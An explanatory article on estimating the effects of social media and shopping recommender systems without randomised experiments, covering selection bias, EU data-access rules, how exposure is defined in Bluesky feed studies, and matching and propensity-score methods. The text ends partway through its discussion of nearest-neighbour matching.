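# Measuring the effects of recommender systems without randomised experiments: matched comparison groups and related quasi-experimental designs

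## Why recommender effects are often studied without experiments

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items, such as posts, videos or products, for a user. This selection and ranking is called algorithmic curation. Facebook, X and Reddit use recommender systems to build their feeds, and Amazon uses one to list products that other customers also bought. Researchers and regulators want to know how these systems affect people, including whether they make users more hostile to political opponents or lead them to buy things they would otherwise have passed over.

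The most direct way to measure a recommender's effect is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets the recommender. Platforms run such experiments routinely, but outsiders usually cannot, so they compare users, items or periods exposed to a recommender with similar ones that were not. A study that estimates a causal effect from groups not assigned at random is called a quasi-experiment.

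The effect of a recommender is hard to measure because a good recommender shows people what they were already likely to want. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of a shopper who comes to Amazon for winter gloves, notices a recommended hat and clicks on it. Counting clicks would attribute that visit to the recommender. But someone shopping for winter clothes might well have searched for a hat anyway, in which case the recommender only helped them find it faster. The problem is common because Amazon bases these recommendations on the same people tending to want both products.

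Estimates based on click counts attribute roughly 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity and revenue to recommenders. Experiments tend to give lower figures. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment on a Latin American shopping site, in which Belluf and colleagues randomly assigned 600,000 users to see recommendations or not for a month. Recommendations raised pageviews per user by 5 to 9 per cent. Because the sites differ, the gap does not measure the error in click counts, but it is consistent with click counts overstating the effect, as in the glove example.

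People also choose their own feeds, and those who choose an algorithmic feed over a chronological one may already spend more time on the platform, follow more accounts or care more about politics. They would differ from other users even without the algorithmic feed.

### Potential outcomes and selection bias

Statisticians make this precise with potential outcomes. Let W be 1 for a user who had the exposure (the contact with the recommender whose effect a study estimates) and 0 for a user who did not. Each user then has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what would happen to that user with the exposure, and Y(0) is what would happen under the alternative condition, such as a chronological feed or no recommendations at all. The causal effect for that user is the difference:

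Y(1) − Y(0)

Nobody can observe this difference, because the same user cannot both have and not have the exposure over the same stretch of time. Researchers therefore work with averages over groups. Writing E for an average, the average effect over all users is

E(Y(1) − Y(0))

and the effect on the exposed, often written ATT for "average treatment effect on the treated", is

E(Y(1) − Y(0) | W = 1)

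where the bar means "among those with". The first is the figure a regulator would want when deciding whether everyone should have the feature. The second answers what the feature has done to the people who use it. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, chose the effect on the exposed for their work on Twitter, and most matched studies of recommenders aim at it too.

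A raw comparison takes the average outcome of the exposed group and subtracts the average outcome of the unexposed. The exposed users reveal their Y(1) and the unexposed users reveal their Y(0), so the raw difference equals

E(Y(1) | W = 1) − E(Y(0) | W = 0)

Now subtract and add E(Y(0) | W = 1), the average outcome the exposed group would have had without the exposure. The total does not change, but it splits into two terms:

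raw difference = E(Y(1) − Y(0) | W = 1) + ( E(Y(0) | W = 1) − E(Y(0) | W = 0) )

The first term is the effect on the exposed. The second is selection bias, the difference between the two groups that would exist even if nobody were exposed.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 users choose an algorithmic feed. They read for 50 minutes a day, and would have read for 40 without the feed. The other 60 read for 20 minutes a day, and would have read for 24 with it. The raw difference between the groups is 50 − 20 = 30 minutes. Only 10 of these minutes are the feed's effect on the people who chose it. The other 20 arise because those people would have read more anyway. The average effect over all 100 users is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 minutes, which is below 10 because the feed would add less reading for the people who did not choose it.

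Selection can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. For example, a filter for offensive replies might appeal mainly to people who get a lot of them. Its users might receive 12 a week without it and 8 with it, while everyone else receives 3. The filter would then remove 4 a week for each user, but in a raw comparison its users would receive 5 more than other people.

Random assignment removes the second term. If a coin toss decides who is exposed, the two groups have the same Y(0) on average, and any remaining gap is due to chance and shrinks as the groups grow. Without random assignment, the gap comes from confounders, which affect both exposure and the outcome. A quasi-experiment tries to find a comparison group whose outcomes match what the exposed group's would have been without the exposure. Because E(Y(0) | W = 1) is unobservable, researchers can gather evidence for or against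 this match but cannot prove it.

### Who can randomise

Platforms can run randomised tests, also called A/B tests, and regularly do. They give a feature to a small random portion of their users and withhold it from another. Users may still decline the feature. In the Twitter tests that Milli and colleagues analysed, the control group never had the feature, while the other group had it by default and could turn it off, as between one and ten per cent did. The difference between the two groups, including people who turned the feature off, is the effect of offering it. Dividing that difference by the share of people who kept the feature gives the effect on those people. For example, if the offer adds 9 minutes of use on average and 90 per cent keep the feature, the effect on those who kept it is 10 minutes. This holds only if the offer has no effect on people who turn the feature off. Milli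 and colleagues explain that this might not be true, because a user who turns off friend suggestions may already have built a network from them and may stay on the platform because of it.

Platforms also have reasons to avoid experiments. Sharma and colleagues note that switching recommendations off takes time or reduces revenue, and can make a site worse to use. Critics have also objected that platforms experiment on people with little consent. Much of that criticism followed a Facebook study that altered news feeds to see whether more positive or negative posts changed users' moods.

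Researchers outside a platform have two main ways to randomise without its help. They can pay users to adopt a randomly chosen setting, as researchers did in a 2023 field experiment on X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Or they can alter the feed in the participant's browser. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that participants install. It intercepts the posts that the platform sends, scores them, and moves some up or down before the page displays them. The team used this method on X with 1,256 participants over ten days before the 2024 US presidential election. A language model scored political posts for anti-democratic content, and the extension showed some groups more of it and others less. Compared with a control group whose feeds were unchanged, people who saw less of this content reported less hostility towards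 the other party, and people who saw more reported greater hostility.

These experiments are good evidence about what they cover, but they leave a lot out. Most obviously, nobody can go back and randomise the feeds that people saw during an earlier election, or in the month when a platform rewrote its ranking. Long-term effects are nearly as hard to study. An experiment lasting ten days or a month can show a change in mood or clicks, but changes in whom people follow or what they believe may take years, and few research teams could afford to pay thousands of people for that long.

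Piccardi and colleagues say that their method also cannot change the feeds of entire groups together, so it measures effects on individuals but not what happens when everyone's feed changes and people start to post differently in response. The extension can normally rearrange only the posts that the platform has already picked, which limits how much it can promote kinds of posts that the platform's algorithm rarely selects.

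Finally, the participants are volunteers who agreed to install software that reads and changes their feed, and they used the platform in a web browser, not in a phone app. The effect on them may differ from the effect on people who would have refused.

Historical records can, in principle, fill all four gaps. They exist for past events and long periods, and they include people who would never join a study. However, outsiders may not be able to get them.

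### Access to platform data

Researchers' access to platform data worsened before it slowly began to improve. Twitter, now X, ended free academic access to its programming interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) describes a growing mismatch between the demand for independent evidence and what researchers can obtain.

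The European Union has gone furthest in making data access a legal duty. Its Digital Services Act puts the heaviest obligations on the largest online platforms, those that at least 10 per cent of the EU population visit each month. As Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026), these platforms must give researchers access to their data and offer a recommender option that does not rely on profiling. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for a breach. It added Reddit to the list of these platforms in August 2026.

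Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get platform data, which the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to a platform for data that are already public, such as a library of public posts. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a regulator can request data that are not public. Both routes are only for research on systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or minors.

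The second route matters more for studying recommenders, because public posts do not record who saw them. Its detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, and Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) lists recommendations and algorithms among the systems that researchers may ask about. During the negotiations, researchers also asked for the results of platforms' own A/B tests, which would let outsiders check a quasi-experiment against a randomised result.

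In practice, researchers' access to data lags well behind what the law provides. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in the EU discussions on the rules, reported significant barriers. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk on these barriers that Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS gave at a Hamburg conference in September 2026. By then, regulators had not approved any request under Article 40(4). An applicant must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interests, show that the data are not available by other means, and prepare a data management plan and a data protection assessment. A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each. The regulator in the platform's home country, which for most platforms is Ireland,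 decides on the application. Applications for public data also have uneven results, because platforms disagree about what counts as public.

Enforcement is slow, as the case of X shows. The Commission fined the company in December 2025 for breaching the Act, and accepted its plan to comply in July 2026. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), X will give eligible researchers free access to public data and drop the contract terms that forbid them to scrape it. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, judged the plan insufficient. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an audit will follow. The US government has said it will join the effort to overturn the €120 million fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

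The rule on recommender options also affects what researchers can compare. The European Data Protection Board, which unites the EU's privacy regulators, wants platforms to present the options equally, without nudging users towards profiling. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) add that a platform should stop collecting data to profile a user while the non-profiling option is active. Equal presentation may lead more people to switch personalisation off, which would enlarge the comparison group, but the platform would hold less information about them for researchers to use in matching.

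### Comparing users, periods and items

Outsiders without an experiment have three basic comparisons to choose from. One compares users who had the exposure with users who did not, over the same period. Researchers usually match the two groups first, choosing or weighting comparison users so that they resemble the exposed users before exposure. Matching adjusts for differences captured in the records, but not for motives that the records do not reflect. When Milli and colleagues checked estimates from self-selected Twitter users against randomised results, most of the estimates had the wrong sign.

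A comparison between periods looks at the same users, or the same platform, before and after a change. Users' fixed traits cannot explain the difference, but anything else that happened at the time can. Sharma and colleagues found that recommendations usually brought in about 30 per cent of visits to Amazon product pages, and that the share fell to about 25 per cent over the winter holidays, perhaps because shoppers were looking for specific gifts. Anyone who evaluated a November change to the recommender by comparing October with December would mistake that dip for an effect of the change.

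A comparison between items, rather than people, estimates how much traffic or how many sales a recommendation brings to a product, video or page. The main risk is crediting the recommendation with clicks or sales that would have happened anyway, since recommended items are usually ones that people already wanted. Sharma and colleagues looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them stayed flat. Extra clicks on the recommended products during the jump are then hard to attribute to a wider rise in demand.

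What the researcher can see, and how the exposure came about, largely settle the choice:

| Situation | Comparison | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Users opt in or out of the recommender | Between users, after matching on behaviour before the choice | The records capture whatever drove the choice and also affects the outcome |
| The platform releases a feature to some users only | Between users and periods together: the change in one group minus the change in the other | Without the feature, both groups would have changed by the same amount |
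| A change reaches every user at once | Between periods, using a long run of data before the change | Nothing else shifted the outcome at the same moment |
| Only traffic to items is visible | Between recommended items and similar unrecommended ones, or around sudden jumps in traffic | Demand for the recommended item did not rise for some other reason |

Some studies fit more than one row. If a platform releases a feature on one type of phone first and lets users turn it off, researchers can compare users by phone or by whether they kept the feature on. The comparison by phone is usually safer, because few people choose a phone with that feature in mind, whereas those who turn it off have acted on their own view of it. Owners of different phones still differ in income and age, so researchers compare how each group changed after the release, not just how the groups differed afterwards.

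## Defining exposure to algorithmic curation

Researchers have to define exposure to a recommender before they can compare exposed and unexposed people. They must choose the unit, the kind of contact that counts as exposure, the alternative condition, the date exposure starts, and the period over which to measure the outcome. Two sound studies of the same feed can report different effects because their designers made different choices.

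### The unit and the kind of contact

The unit is whatever receives the exposure and has its outcome measured. Most studies of social media use people as the unit, while Sharma and colleagues used products on Amazon. A study can also use news outlets, whose traffic may rise or fall when a platform changes its ranking, or entire platforms, which suit questions about changing everyone's feed. Effects can differ between units. A recommender might double the visits to one book without changing how many books each shopper buys, if shoppers buy it in place of another.

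When the unit of analysis is a person, researchers can set the threshold for exposure at several points, and the meaning of "the effect of the algorithm" depends on which they choose.

| Exposure | What the effect then measures |
|---|---|
| The feature is available | What offering the feed does, averaged over people who use it and people who ignore it |
| The setting is on | What the feed does to the people who choose it |
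| An item appears on the screen | What seeing that post or product does |
| The person clicks on the item | What opening it does, leaving out anyone who saw it and reacted without clicking |
| Dose, such as minutes of use or number of posts seen | How the outcome changes with the amount of use |

A definition based on items has a weakness, because a post can reach someone through a recommender, an account they follow, a friend who shares it or a search. The effect of seeing the post is an effect of algorithmic curation only if the recommender is the reason the person saw it.

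When exposure is measured as a dose, each user has a potential outcome Y(d) for every amount of use d, and the effect of that amount is Y(d) − Y(0). Researchers who report a single effect per post seen also assume that the hundredth post matters as much as the first. Because users choose their own dose, selection bias arises here too.

### The alternative condition

The expression Y(1) − Y(0) does not specify which alternative to the feed Y(0) refers to. Without the feed being studied, a user might see a chronological feed or one ranked by a different algorithm, or might spend the time off the platform. The same feed could increase the amount of political news people see compared with a chronological feed and reduce it compared with a rival algorithm.

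What people used before the study also matters. In the 2023 field experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 active US users. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had been on the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24 per cent on the chronological one.

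Let Y(a, b) be a user's outcome after using feed a before the study and feed b during it, where 1 is the algorithmic feed and 0 is the chronological one. Switching the algorithm on has the effect Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). Switching it off has the effect Y(1, 0) − Y(1, 1). If the earlier feed had no lasting influence, the two effects would be the same size with opposite signs.

The experiment gave a different result. Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry partly to the algorithm leading users to follow conservative political activists, whom they kept following after switching it off. People had also picked their original feeds themselves,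 so some of the asymmetry may arise because the 24 per cent on the chronological feed react differently from everyone else.

A researcher comparing current users of chronological and algorithmic feeds needs to know which feeds both groups used before, because someone who left the algorithmic feed last month may still have the connections they made through its recommendations.

### Start dates and outcome periods

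The start date of exposure divides each person's record into a baseline period, which researchers use to find similar comparison users, and a later period in which they measure the outcome. If researchers set this date too late, part of the effect falls into the baseline. Suppose someone reads a science feed for two months before first liking a post in it, and the reading leads them to write more about science. A researcher who dates exposure from that first like will match this person with someone who already writes just as much about science, and will miss the increase.

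On older platforms, most people's exposure to algorithmic curation began long before the earliest records outsiders can obtain. Bluesky, a newer microblogging platform similar to X, lets anyone build a recommender, called a custom feed, that other users can add to their app. According to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024), Bluesky introduced custom feeds in May 2023, so no user could have been exposed to one before then.

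Comparison users never had the exposure, so they have no start date. Researchers assign them a placebo date, usually drawn at random from the exposed users' start dates, so that outside events fall at similar times relative to the start dates in both groups. For example, Bluesky stopped requiring an invitation to join in February 2024, and activity roughly doubled. If most exposed users started before that month and most placebo dates fell after it, the comparison would confuse the feed's effect with the effect of the new users arriving.

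The outcome period determines whether a study captures a first reaction or a lasting change. For example, *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that signs of stress in users' posts jumped after their first contact with Bluesky's News feed, then partly faded over two months. A longer period also includes more people who have stopped using the feed.

### Records that reveal exposure

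The records a researcher can get often settle these choices in practice.

Platform logs come closest to showing what people saw. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) describe a custom feed they built for Bluesky that collects posts about research papers from the accounts a user follows. Each time someone opens the feed, Bluesky sends that person's identifier to the researchers' server, which returns a list of posts. The logs therefore show who opened the feed, when, and which posts it offered. They cover about 1.5 million sessions between March and September 2025.

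Even these logs don't show exactly what a user saw. Bluesky sometimes loads a feed before the user looks at it, and the logs don't distinguish this from a real visit. Bluesky also filters the list before displaying it, for example to remove deleted posts. According to AT Protocol's developer guide *Custom Feeds*, a feed's operator can also choose to receive reports of likes, reposts and other interactions. Greenwood and Garg add that since October 2025 Bluesky has told operators when a user interacts with a post while in their feed. Outsiders can get these logs and reports only if they run the feed themselves or its operator shares the data.

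Public posts show what people did but very little of what they saw. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, collected data on 88,302 Bluesky custom feeds. Because no public signal shows who has pinned or viewed a feed, they used likes of the feed itself as a proxy for subscriptions. The median feed had three likes. *Bluesky* (2024) confirms that saving a feed is private and liking it is public. A post's appearance in a feed is also poor evidence that its author knows the feed exists, because many feeds pick up any post that contains a keyword. One feed creator told Zhou and colleagues that people's posts appear in the feed even if they have never heard of it.

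Reconstructing what a feed displayed is also difficult. Most custom feeds return only the last one to seven days of posts, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*, so a researcher who wants a complete record has to collect posts as they appear.

**Browser panels** consist of volunteers who install an extension that logs their browsing. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), a study of YouTube, the extension recorded the pages people visited, the time of each visit and the links embedded in those pages, and took snapshots of selected pages. *GESIS Surf* (2026) offers open-source software for running such panels over long periods. Extensions miss phone apps, as noted earlier, and attract few volunteers. Gauthier and colleagues offered extra payment for running a Chrome extension that captured the first 100 posts in each feed. The first survey had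 6,043 respondents, but only 784 people ran the extension at that stage.

**Donated data** are records that participants hand over themselves. In *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018), the researchers could not see the browsing logs during the experiment. They asked participants for the logs at the end and advised them to remove anything private first. This protects privacy, but it can hide effects on browsing about sensitive topics, such as health or politics.

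Self-report is the cheapest way to record exposure, but it is a weak measure of how much exposure people had. *How we browse* (2021) compared people's estimates of their daily browsing with logs and found that 77.4 per cent overestimated. The average error was an overestimate of 1.41 hours a day. People may be better at remembering which setting they used. In the X experiment, 85 per cent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among the smaller group with the extension, the researchers observed 89 per cent on the correct feed.

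### A study of Bluesky feeds and language

In *Algorithmic Cultivation*, Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried to measure exposure from public posts alone, by asking whether people who use a feed start to write like the posts in it. Their data came from the Bluesky dataset described in *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (Failla and Rossetti, 2024), which contains 235 million posts by about 4 million accounts from February 2023 to March 2024, together with the posts carried by 11 popular custom feeds.

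Pal and colleagues chose three of these feeds. News carries headlines from verified news organisations. Science carries posts by scientists and science communicators. Blacksky carries posts by Black users, who can ask its administrator to add them. Once they are added, everything they post appears in the feed.

Since the dataset does not show who viewed a feed, the study defined exposure as a user's first engagement with it, which could be liking, reposting, quoting or commenting on a post that the feed carried, posting something that appeared in it, or publicly liking the feed itself (which the dataset calls a "bookmark"). The date of this engagement became the start date, and users needed at least 30 days of history before it.

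Comparison users had posted on Bluesky but never engaged with the feed in question, and the researchers gave them placebo dates drawn from the exposed users' dates. The comparison users could have used other Bluesky feeds, including the chronological feed and other algorithmic ones, so the alternative condition is a mixture of these.

The initial pools held 368,513 exposed users and 2,001,915 comparison users. The researchers used 520 characteristics from the baseline period, such as how often people posted and which words they used, to estimate each user's propensity score, the probability of being exposed. They then compared exposed and unexposed users with similar scores. They checked balance using the standardised mean difference, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, and treated values below 0.15 as adequate.

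| | News | Blacksky | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed users after matching | 66,113 | 94,886 | 56,355 |
| Comparison users after matching | 74,850 | 100,364 | 58,943 |
| Largest imbalance before matching | 1.375 | 1.678 | 1.348 |
| Largest imbalance after matching | 0.130 | 0.211 | 0.118 |
| Characteristics still above 0.15 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Effect on similarity to the feed's style | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
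| Effect on similarity to the feed's meaning | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

The effects in the last two rows are also in standard deviations. To measure style, the researchers calculated how closely a user's rates of pronouns, function words and references to time matched the average for all posts in the feed. To measure meaning, they used a language model that turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. Exposed users wrote "I" less often and "they" more often than comparison users, and used less internet slang.

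Each effect is the exposed group's average after the start date minus the comparison group's average after its placebo dates. The calculation does not subtract the groups' earlier averages, so any gap left after matching counts as part of the effect. This matters most for Blacksky, where the effect on meaning (0.19) is smaller than the largest remaining imbalance (0.211). The characteristics that Pal and colleagues list for matching also do not include how similar in meaning a user's posts already were to the feed. Comparing changes over time would deal with both problems if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

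Pal and colleagues make a reasonable case for studying Bluesky. On most platforms the algorithm is always on and outsiders cannot tell who has been affected by it, whereas Bluesky users choose their feeds, which makes it possible to compare them before and after exposure. They call their definition conservative because a user's first engagement is the earliest verifiable sign that the user came across the feed's content. They acknowledge that their design does not establish causality, that it covers three feeds on one platform up to March 2024, and that results may differ elsewhere. They recommend using natural experiments or changes made by platforms to strengthen causal claims.

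### Problems with engagement as a measure of exposure

Their argument holds for Bluesky's design, but a user's choice of feed is visible mainly to that feed's operator. The public dataset records engagement with posts, which people can also find without the feed. Greenwood and Garg note that public records do not show whether a like came from their feed.

The dataset's counts suggest that this affects nearly everyone in the study. Across the three feeds, Failla and Rossetti recorded 8,410 likes of the feeds themselves and 3,355 authors whose posts appeared in them. Even if these were all different people, they would be only about 3 per cent of the 368,513 exposed users. The other 97 per cent must have qualified by liking, reposting, quoting or commenting on a post that one of the feeds carried. The News feed, for example, drew on only 75 accounts. Anyone who followed one of those news organisations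 and liked a headline in their ordinary timeline would count as exposed to the News feed, even if they had never opened it. For most users, then, the estimate describes what is associated with engaging with these authors by any route, and the algorithm may have played no part.

One fix is to count only people who liked the feed itself as exposed. Failla and Rossetti propose a similar approach, comparing users' activity before and after they bookmark a feed. The groups would be much smaller, with 1,314 feed likes for News, 2,590 for Blacksky and 4,506 for Science. The best comparison group would be people who engage with the same authors but have not liked the feed, since they see much of the same content without choosing the recommender.

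Defining exposure by engagement wrongly puts people who read a feed without ever engaging with it in the comparison group. There may be many of these silent viewers, since users of Paper Skygest liked fewer than 1 per cent of the research posts it showed them. Someone who likes each post with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others, has about a 60 per cent chance of liking none of 50 posts.

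The damage from both errors can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose that reading a feed changes an outcome by δ for everyone who reads it, and that the groups are otherwise alike. If a share p₁ of the exposed group and a share p₀ of the comparison group really read the feed, the difference between the groups is

(p₁ − p₀) × δ

If exposure has a true effect of 10 points, but only 60 per cent of the group classed as exposed and 10 per cent of the comparison group were actually exposed, a study would report an effect of 5 points. Errors of this kind shrink an effect, so they cannot by themselves explain why Pal and colleagues found large ones. Researchers can correct them by using the operator's logs, which record people who open a feed and do nothing. If logs exist for only a sample of users, researchers can estimate the two shares from that sample and divide the difference in outcomes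 between the groups by the difference between the shares. This still assumes that the groups are otherwise alike.

Posting into a feed counts as exposure, and the outcome is similarity to the feed's average, which includes those same posts. This overlap biases the results in the direction of the findings. It is especially strong for Blacksky, because the feed carries everything its members write, so its average style is the average style of its members. Pal and colleagues found that exposed users who posted more were closer to Blacksky's language, and they suggest that people who write within the community adopt its voice. But members may have written that way before they joined, and the feed's average would reflect it.

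At most 1,564 of the 94,886 matched Blacksky users can have posted in the feed, too few to account for the overall results. Comments and quotes are likely to matter more. Someone who replies to a post about a new telescope will probably write about telescopes. Exposed users could write such replies after their start date, while comparison users, by definition, never replied to a post from the feed. The exposed group's writing would therefore move closer to the feed even if their other posts stayed the same.

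Researchers could fix this by excluding from the outcome any text that appeared in the feed or responded to a post in it, then checking whether people's remaining posts changed. They could also calculate the feed's average only from posts that other people wrote before the user's start date.

The most serious problem may be that an exposed user's start date is a day on which that person was active, while a placebo date can fall on any day, including one after the person has stopped using Bluesky. The latter is quite likely, because among the accounts in Failla and Rossetti's data that ever posted, half had fewer than 50 days between their first and last posts.

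People's online activities tend to rise together. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2011), in *Here, There, and Everywhere*, called the error this causes activity bias. In their work on advertising, people were much more likely to search for a brand on a day when they saw an advertisement for it than on other recent days, for reasons unrelated to the advertisement. The same pattern would make Bluesky users seem to change after they first engaged with a feed, because they were more active online that week.

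Requiring that comparison users never engage with the feed also tends to select people who were less active or left the platform early. The more people post and like, the more likely they are to eventually engage with a post from the feed and be excluded from the comparison group.

Pal and colleagues report that the average length of words was 78 per cent higher among exposed users than comparison users for News, 68 per cent higher for Blacksky and 93 per cent higher for Science. English words average between four and five letters, and a feed could not plausibly lead its readers to use words nearly twice as long. The comparison group may include many people who wrote nothing after their placebo date and whose word length was entered as zero. The researchers excluded users with "no posting activity in either period", which may have removed only people who were silent in both. Another possible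 explanation is that the software counted web addresses as very long words. The first explanation seems more likely, because *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News*, which used the same dataset but dropped users with no activity after the start date, reported almost equal averages of 4.23 for exposed users and 4.45 for comparison users. If zeros did enter the averages, they would also inflate the effects on style and meaning, because an empty record does not resemble any feed.

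Pal and colleagues checked whether placebo dates were distributed like real ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It was 0.05 for Blacksky, 0.12 for News and 0.19 for Science. A value of 0.19 means that, by some date, the share of users who had already started was 19 percentage points higher in one group than in the other. They describe these gaps as not statistically significant, but with more than 50,000 users in each group, any gap above about 0.01 would be, so they may have run the test on a much smaller set of numbers, such as weekly totals. The check compares only the distributions of dates, so it cannot show whether people were active on the placebo dates they were assigned.

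A better placebo date would be a day on which the comparison user did something similar. For an exposed user who first liked a Science post on 3 February, researchers could choose someone who, on the same day, liked a post that no studied feed had carried. They could also let people serve as comparison users until they first engage with the feed, so that nobody's place in the group depends on what they did later. Leaving out the first few days after the start date would reduce the effect of a busy week. If someone stops posting, researchers should report that as a separate outcome, not as a very low style score.

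Greenwood and Garg took a different approach to the same problem with Paper Skygest. They set the start date as the first time a person opened the feed, according to their logs, and compared the week before with the week after. They limited this to 796 people who had already liked at least one research post and one other post during the week before that, which excluded most newcomers to Bluesky. Likes of research posts rose by an average of 0.56 per person. Because people may open a new feed when they are more active in general, the researchers also measured the share of each person's likes that went to research posts. It rose by 3.5 percentage points, which a general rise in activity would not explain. However, a new interest in research could produce the same result by leading someone both to try the feed and to like more papers.

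## Building a matched comparison group

Once researchers have decided who counts as exposed, they can match those users with similar unexposed ones.

Suppose a platform adds an optional algorithmic feed, and a researcher sorts 2,000 users into light and heavy readers by how long they read in the month before the launch.

| | Exposed users | Their minutes a day | Comparison users | Their minutes a day | Gap |
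|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 200 | 22 | 800 | 20 | 2 |
| Heavy users | 800 | 62 | 200 | 60 | 2 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 54 | 1,000 | 28 | 26 |

Overall, exposed users read for 26 minutes a day more than the others, but among users of the same type the gap is only 2 minutes. The other 24 minutes arise because heavy users were more likely to choose the feed. To estimate the effect on the exposed, the researcher averages the two gaps, giving each as much weight as it has exposed users:

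(200 × 2 + 800 × 2) / 1,000 = 2 minutes

Comparing exposed and unexposed users of the same type gives the right answer only if both groups would have read for equally long without the feed. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability.

Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, advises researchers to build the comparison group as if they were designing an experiment, without looking at the outcomes. They can then try several methods and keep the one that produces the most similar groups, with no risk of choosing one because it gives the result they hoped for.

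### Choosing the characteristics

Researchers should match on everything they believe is related to both exposure and the outcome. According to Stuart, leaving out an important confounder can cause large bias, while including an irrelevant characteristic usually reduces precision only slightly. Methods that use only a few convenient characteristics, such as age and sex, tend to perform poorly. In a study of feeds, the most useful characteristics are usually earlier values of the outcome, along with how active people were, how long they had been on the platform and whom they followed. Matching on these also adjusts for unrecorded traits, to the extent that those traits are correlated with the matched characteristics.

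Researchers should not match on anything that exposure could have changed. Suppose a feed leads people to follow ten more accounts, and those accounts lead them to read more. If researchers match on the number of accounts people follow at the end of the study, they pair each feed user with someone who follows as many accounts without the feed, so the estimated effect leaves out the extra reading that came from the new accounts. Dropping users who stop posting after exposure can cause a similar error, because the feed may be the reason they stopped.

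Some characteristics predict exposure almost perfectly. If everyone who uses a science feed joined through the same university, and nobody else did, researchers cannot use the records to separate the effect of the feed from that of the university. Stuart warns against dropping the characteristic to solve this problem, unless the researcher is confident that it is unrelated to the outcome.

### Exact and coarsened exact matching

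Exact matching compares exposed user i with unexposed user j only if all their recorded characteristics are identical:

Xᵢ = Xⱼ

Exact matching pairs exposed and unexposed people whose recorded characteristics are identical. It needs no statistical model and leaves no difference between the groups in those characteristics, but matches become scarce as characteristics are added, because twenty yes-or-no characteristics already have more than a million possible combinations. Stuart cites a 1947 study by Chapin that started with 671 exposed and 523 unexposed people and found only 23 pairs that matched on six categorical characteristics.

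Coarsened exact matching puts each characteristic into broad categories and then matches exactly on those:

C(Xᵢ) = C(Xⱼ)

Coarsened exact matching replaces each value with a category, such as "heavy user" for anyone who reads for more than 40 minutes a day. Researchers drop any combination of categories that contains only exposed or only unexposed users. The method is fast and easy to explain, and it lets researchers decide in advance how large a difference they will tolerate. But users in the same category can still differ. If heavy users who chose the feed already read for 2 minutes a day more than other heavy users, a 2-minute difference measured afterwards may not be an effect of the feed.

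A third option combines all the differences between two people into one number, the Mahalanobis distance:

D = (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)′ Σ⁻¹ (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)

Σ records how much each characteristic varies and how the characteristics vary together, so the formula does not count two closely related measures of activity twice. Stuart reports that the formula works well with fewer than about eight characteristics and worse with many.

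### Methods based on propensity scores

The propensity score reduces any number of characteristics to one number, the probability of being exposed:

e(X) = P(W = 1 | X)

In the example, the score is 200/1,000 = 0.2 for light users and 800/1,000 = 0.8 for heavy users. Researchers normally have to estimate the score, most often with logistic regression.

Rosenbaum and Rubin introduced the propensity score in 1983. They proved that among people with the same score, the recorded characteristics have the same distribution in the exposed and unexposed groups. They also proved that if ignorability holds among people with the same recorded characteristics, it holds among people with the same score. Researchers can therefore compare people with equal scores even if their recorded characteristics differ.

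**Nearest-neighbour matching** pairs each exposed user with the unexposed user whose propensity score e is closest. Researchers often measure closeness on the logit scale, log(e / (1 − e)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. The estimated effect on the exposed is the average over all pairs of Yᵢ − Yⱼ, the exposed user's outcome minus the matched user's. The method is popular because it is simple and shows which unexposed user each exposed user is compared with.

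The details of the matching matter. Suppose the researcher in the example pairs each of the 1,000 exposed users with a different comparison user. The comparison group has only 200 heavy users for the 800 heavy exposed users, so 600 heavy exposed users are paired with light ones. Every comparison user is matched, so the estimate is the raw gap of 26 minutes.

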